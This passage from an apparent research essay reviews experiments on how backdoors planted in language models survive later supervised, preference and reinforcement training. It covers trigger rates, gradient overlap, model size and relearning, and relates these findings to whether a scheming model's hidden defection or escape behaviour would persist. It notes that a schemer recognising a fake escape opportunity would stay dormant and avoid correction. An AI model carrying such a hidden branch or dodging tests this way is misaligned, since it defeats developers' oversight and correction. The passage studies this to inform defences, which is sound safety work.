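The figures for Hu and colleagues' models were low before later training because the models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, not because the backdoor was weak. Once supervised training taught them the format, the backdoor appeared, although none of the supervised examples contained it. After all the training, the largest model carried out the hidden action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of requests, and the middle-sized one did so on 51.9 per cent.

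The models almost never carried out the action when the trigger was absent, and the backdoor had no visible effect on their other abilities. After pretraining, the models with four billion weights averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for a model with no backdoor. The dormant behaviour also survived training on other tasks.

Weight decay was unlikely to remove the backdoor after pretraining. Hu and colleagues used no decay in supervised or preference training, and in reinforcement learning the decay was too weak and the training too short to matter. Given their learning rates and decay, an unused weight would have shrunk to about 0.2 per cent of its initial size over pretraining. But the poisoned documents appeared at random points throughout pretraining, so training kept renewing the backdoor.

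In Zhan and colleagues' models, supervised training removed most of the backdoor's effect in 3,000 steps. Even at the rates in the worked example, weight decay would have shrunk unused weights by 9 per cent in that time, so overwriting is the more likely cause. Reinforcement learning then changed the effect little. In a second test, which placed the trigger at the earliest suitable point in the task, the 30-billion-weight model's backdoor rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from 100 attempts, so chance could easily explain the rise.

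Hu and colleagues note that their hidden action was a fixed command, and that nobody knows whether behaviour that has to adapt to the situation would last as long. A schemer's defection would have to adapt in this way.

### Why some behaviours last longer than others

The number of training steps explains little of the difference between the two experiments. Hu and colleagues' supervised training ran for about 11,000 steps, nearly four times as many as Zhan and colleagues', but left much more of the backdoor in the largest model. Reinforcement learning was short in both experiments, at 150 steps for Zhan and colleagues and a few hundred updates for Hu and colleagues. Its failure to remove the backdoors is therefore only weak evidence that the far longer reinforcement learning some developers use would also fail.

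Whether the later training includes the trigger matters much more. Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors with 20 steps of training on text that contained the trigger, while some of Zhan and colleagues' backdoors still worked after thousands of steps without it. For a schemer, a realistic but fake opportunity to escape would serve as the trigger. If the schemer tried to escape, its developers could train against the defection branch directly. If it recognised that the opportunity was fake, the branch would stay inactive and training would have nothing to correct.

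Later training without the trigger can affect a backdoor if it changes weights the backdoor uses. For example, Huang and colleagues found that adding new backdoors erased a single existing one about 56 per cent of the time. The effect depends on the angle between the backdoor's gradient and that of the later training. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of their models that differed mainly in this angle and found that backdoors lasted longer when their gradients were more compatible with those of the clean task.

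*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* uses a linear approximation of the network to derive the conditions for removing a backdoor. Removal training should move the weights in the opposite direction to backdoor training, and at right angles to the changes that the ordinary task needs.

An earlier experiment fits this account. According to Souly and colleagues, *Persistent pre-training poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that backdoors that made the model produce gibberish survived supervised and preference training, while backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it would directly oppose the compliance backdoors even if the trigger never appeared in the training data.

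Overlap also does more damage to weak features than to strong ones. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, studied this in a small network that learned several artificial tasks in turn. Each feature $i$ had a vector $w_i$ in the network's activations. They took the length of that vector as the feature's strength and measured its overlap with the other features by

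$$S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (w_j \cdot v_i)^2,$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of length one that points in the same direction as $w_i$.

Features lost strength fastest when they were both weak and heavily overlapped with others. Strong features resisted forgetting even when many others shared their direction, and features became more stable with time. Training regularly included some examples from earlier tasks, so the old features were never completely unused. The experiment therefore shows the effect of overlap more clearly than the effect of disuse.

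A hidden policy with small weights is already hard to retrieve under keys. If weak features in large networks behave like those in the small one, such a policy would also be easier to lose in later training when it shared directions with active behaviour.

How the behaviour got into the model also matters. Zhan and colleagues gave their seven-billion-weight model an extra round of preparation to make the backdoor stronger and more compatible with clean training. The backdoor's success rate after supervised training was 74 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without the extra round. Hu and colleagues tried two ways of writing the poisoned documents, using the same amount of poison and the same trigger. In the largest model, one gave a success rate of 92.7 per cent over 32 attempts and the other only 3.2 per cent. Souly and colleagues found that their pretraining backdoors did not survive the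 later training they tried.

The most durable backdoors probably survive longer than a defection branch would, because nobody would choose examples or add extra preparation to make the branch last. But if the branch consisted mostly of useful skills, further training would constantly reinforce it, unlike an artificial backdoor.

Dormant behaviour often survives further training better in larger models. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* and in Hu and colleagues' models became more persistent with size, though repeated runs varied widely. In models with 1.7 billion weights, the final success rate on a single attempt ranged from 1.5 to 25.7 per cent across runs. Bordt and colleagues found that a version of OLMo with 5.9 times as many weights as a smaller one needed about 5.9 times as much new text to forget memorised questions to the same extent.

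Zhan and colleagues' models do not follow the pattern, since the seven-billion-weight model kept more of its backdoor than the 30-billion-weight one. The largest model uses only about three billion of its weights on each token, which may make it more comparable to the smallest. Adding the backdoor also cut its score on a set of real programming problems from 33.7 to 6.7 per cent, so it is a poor test of how size affects persistence.

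### Backdoors that training silences but does not erase

A behaviour that no longer appears may still be partly stored. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning* tested image classifiers after standard methods had apparently removed their backdoors. Training them for a few passes on a data set with a small number of poisoned examples brought the backdoor's success rate back above 80 per cent in most cases. The same training had little effect on classifiers that had never had a backdoor, so the previously backdoored ones must have kept something that made the behaviour quick to relearn.

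The trace of a policy can therefore outlast the policy. A model could not use such a trace to defect unless later training restored the missing parts. In the experiment, poisoned examples supplied that training, but developers who want a well-behaved model would have no reason to provide it. The trace would also be subject to the same drift, overwriting and decay as the policy.
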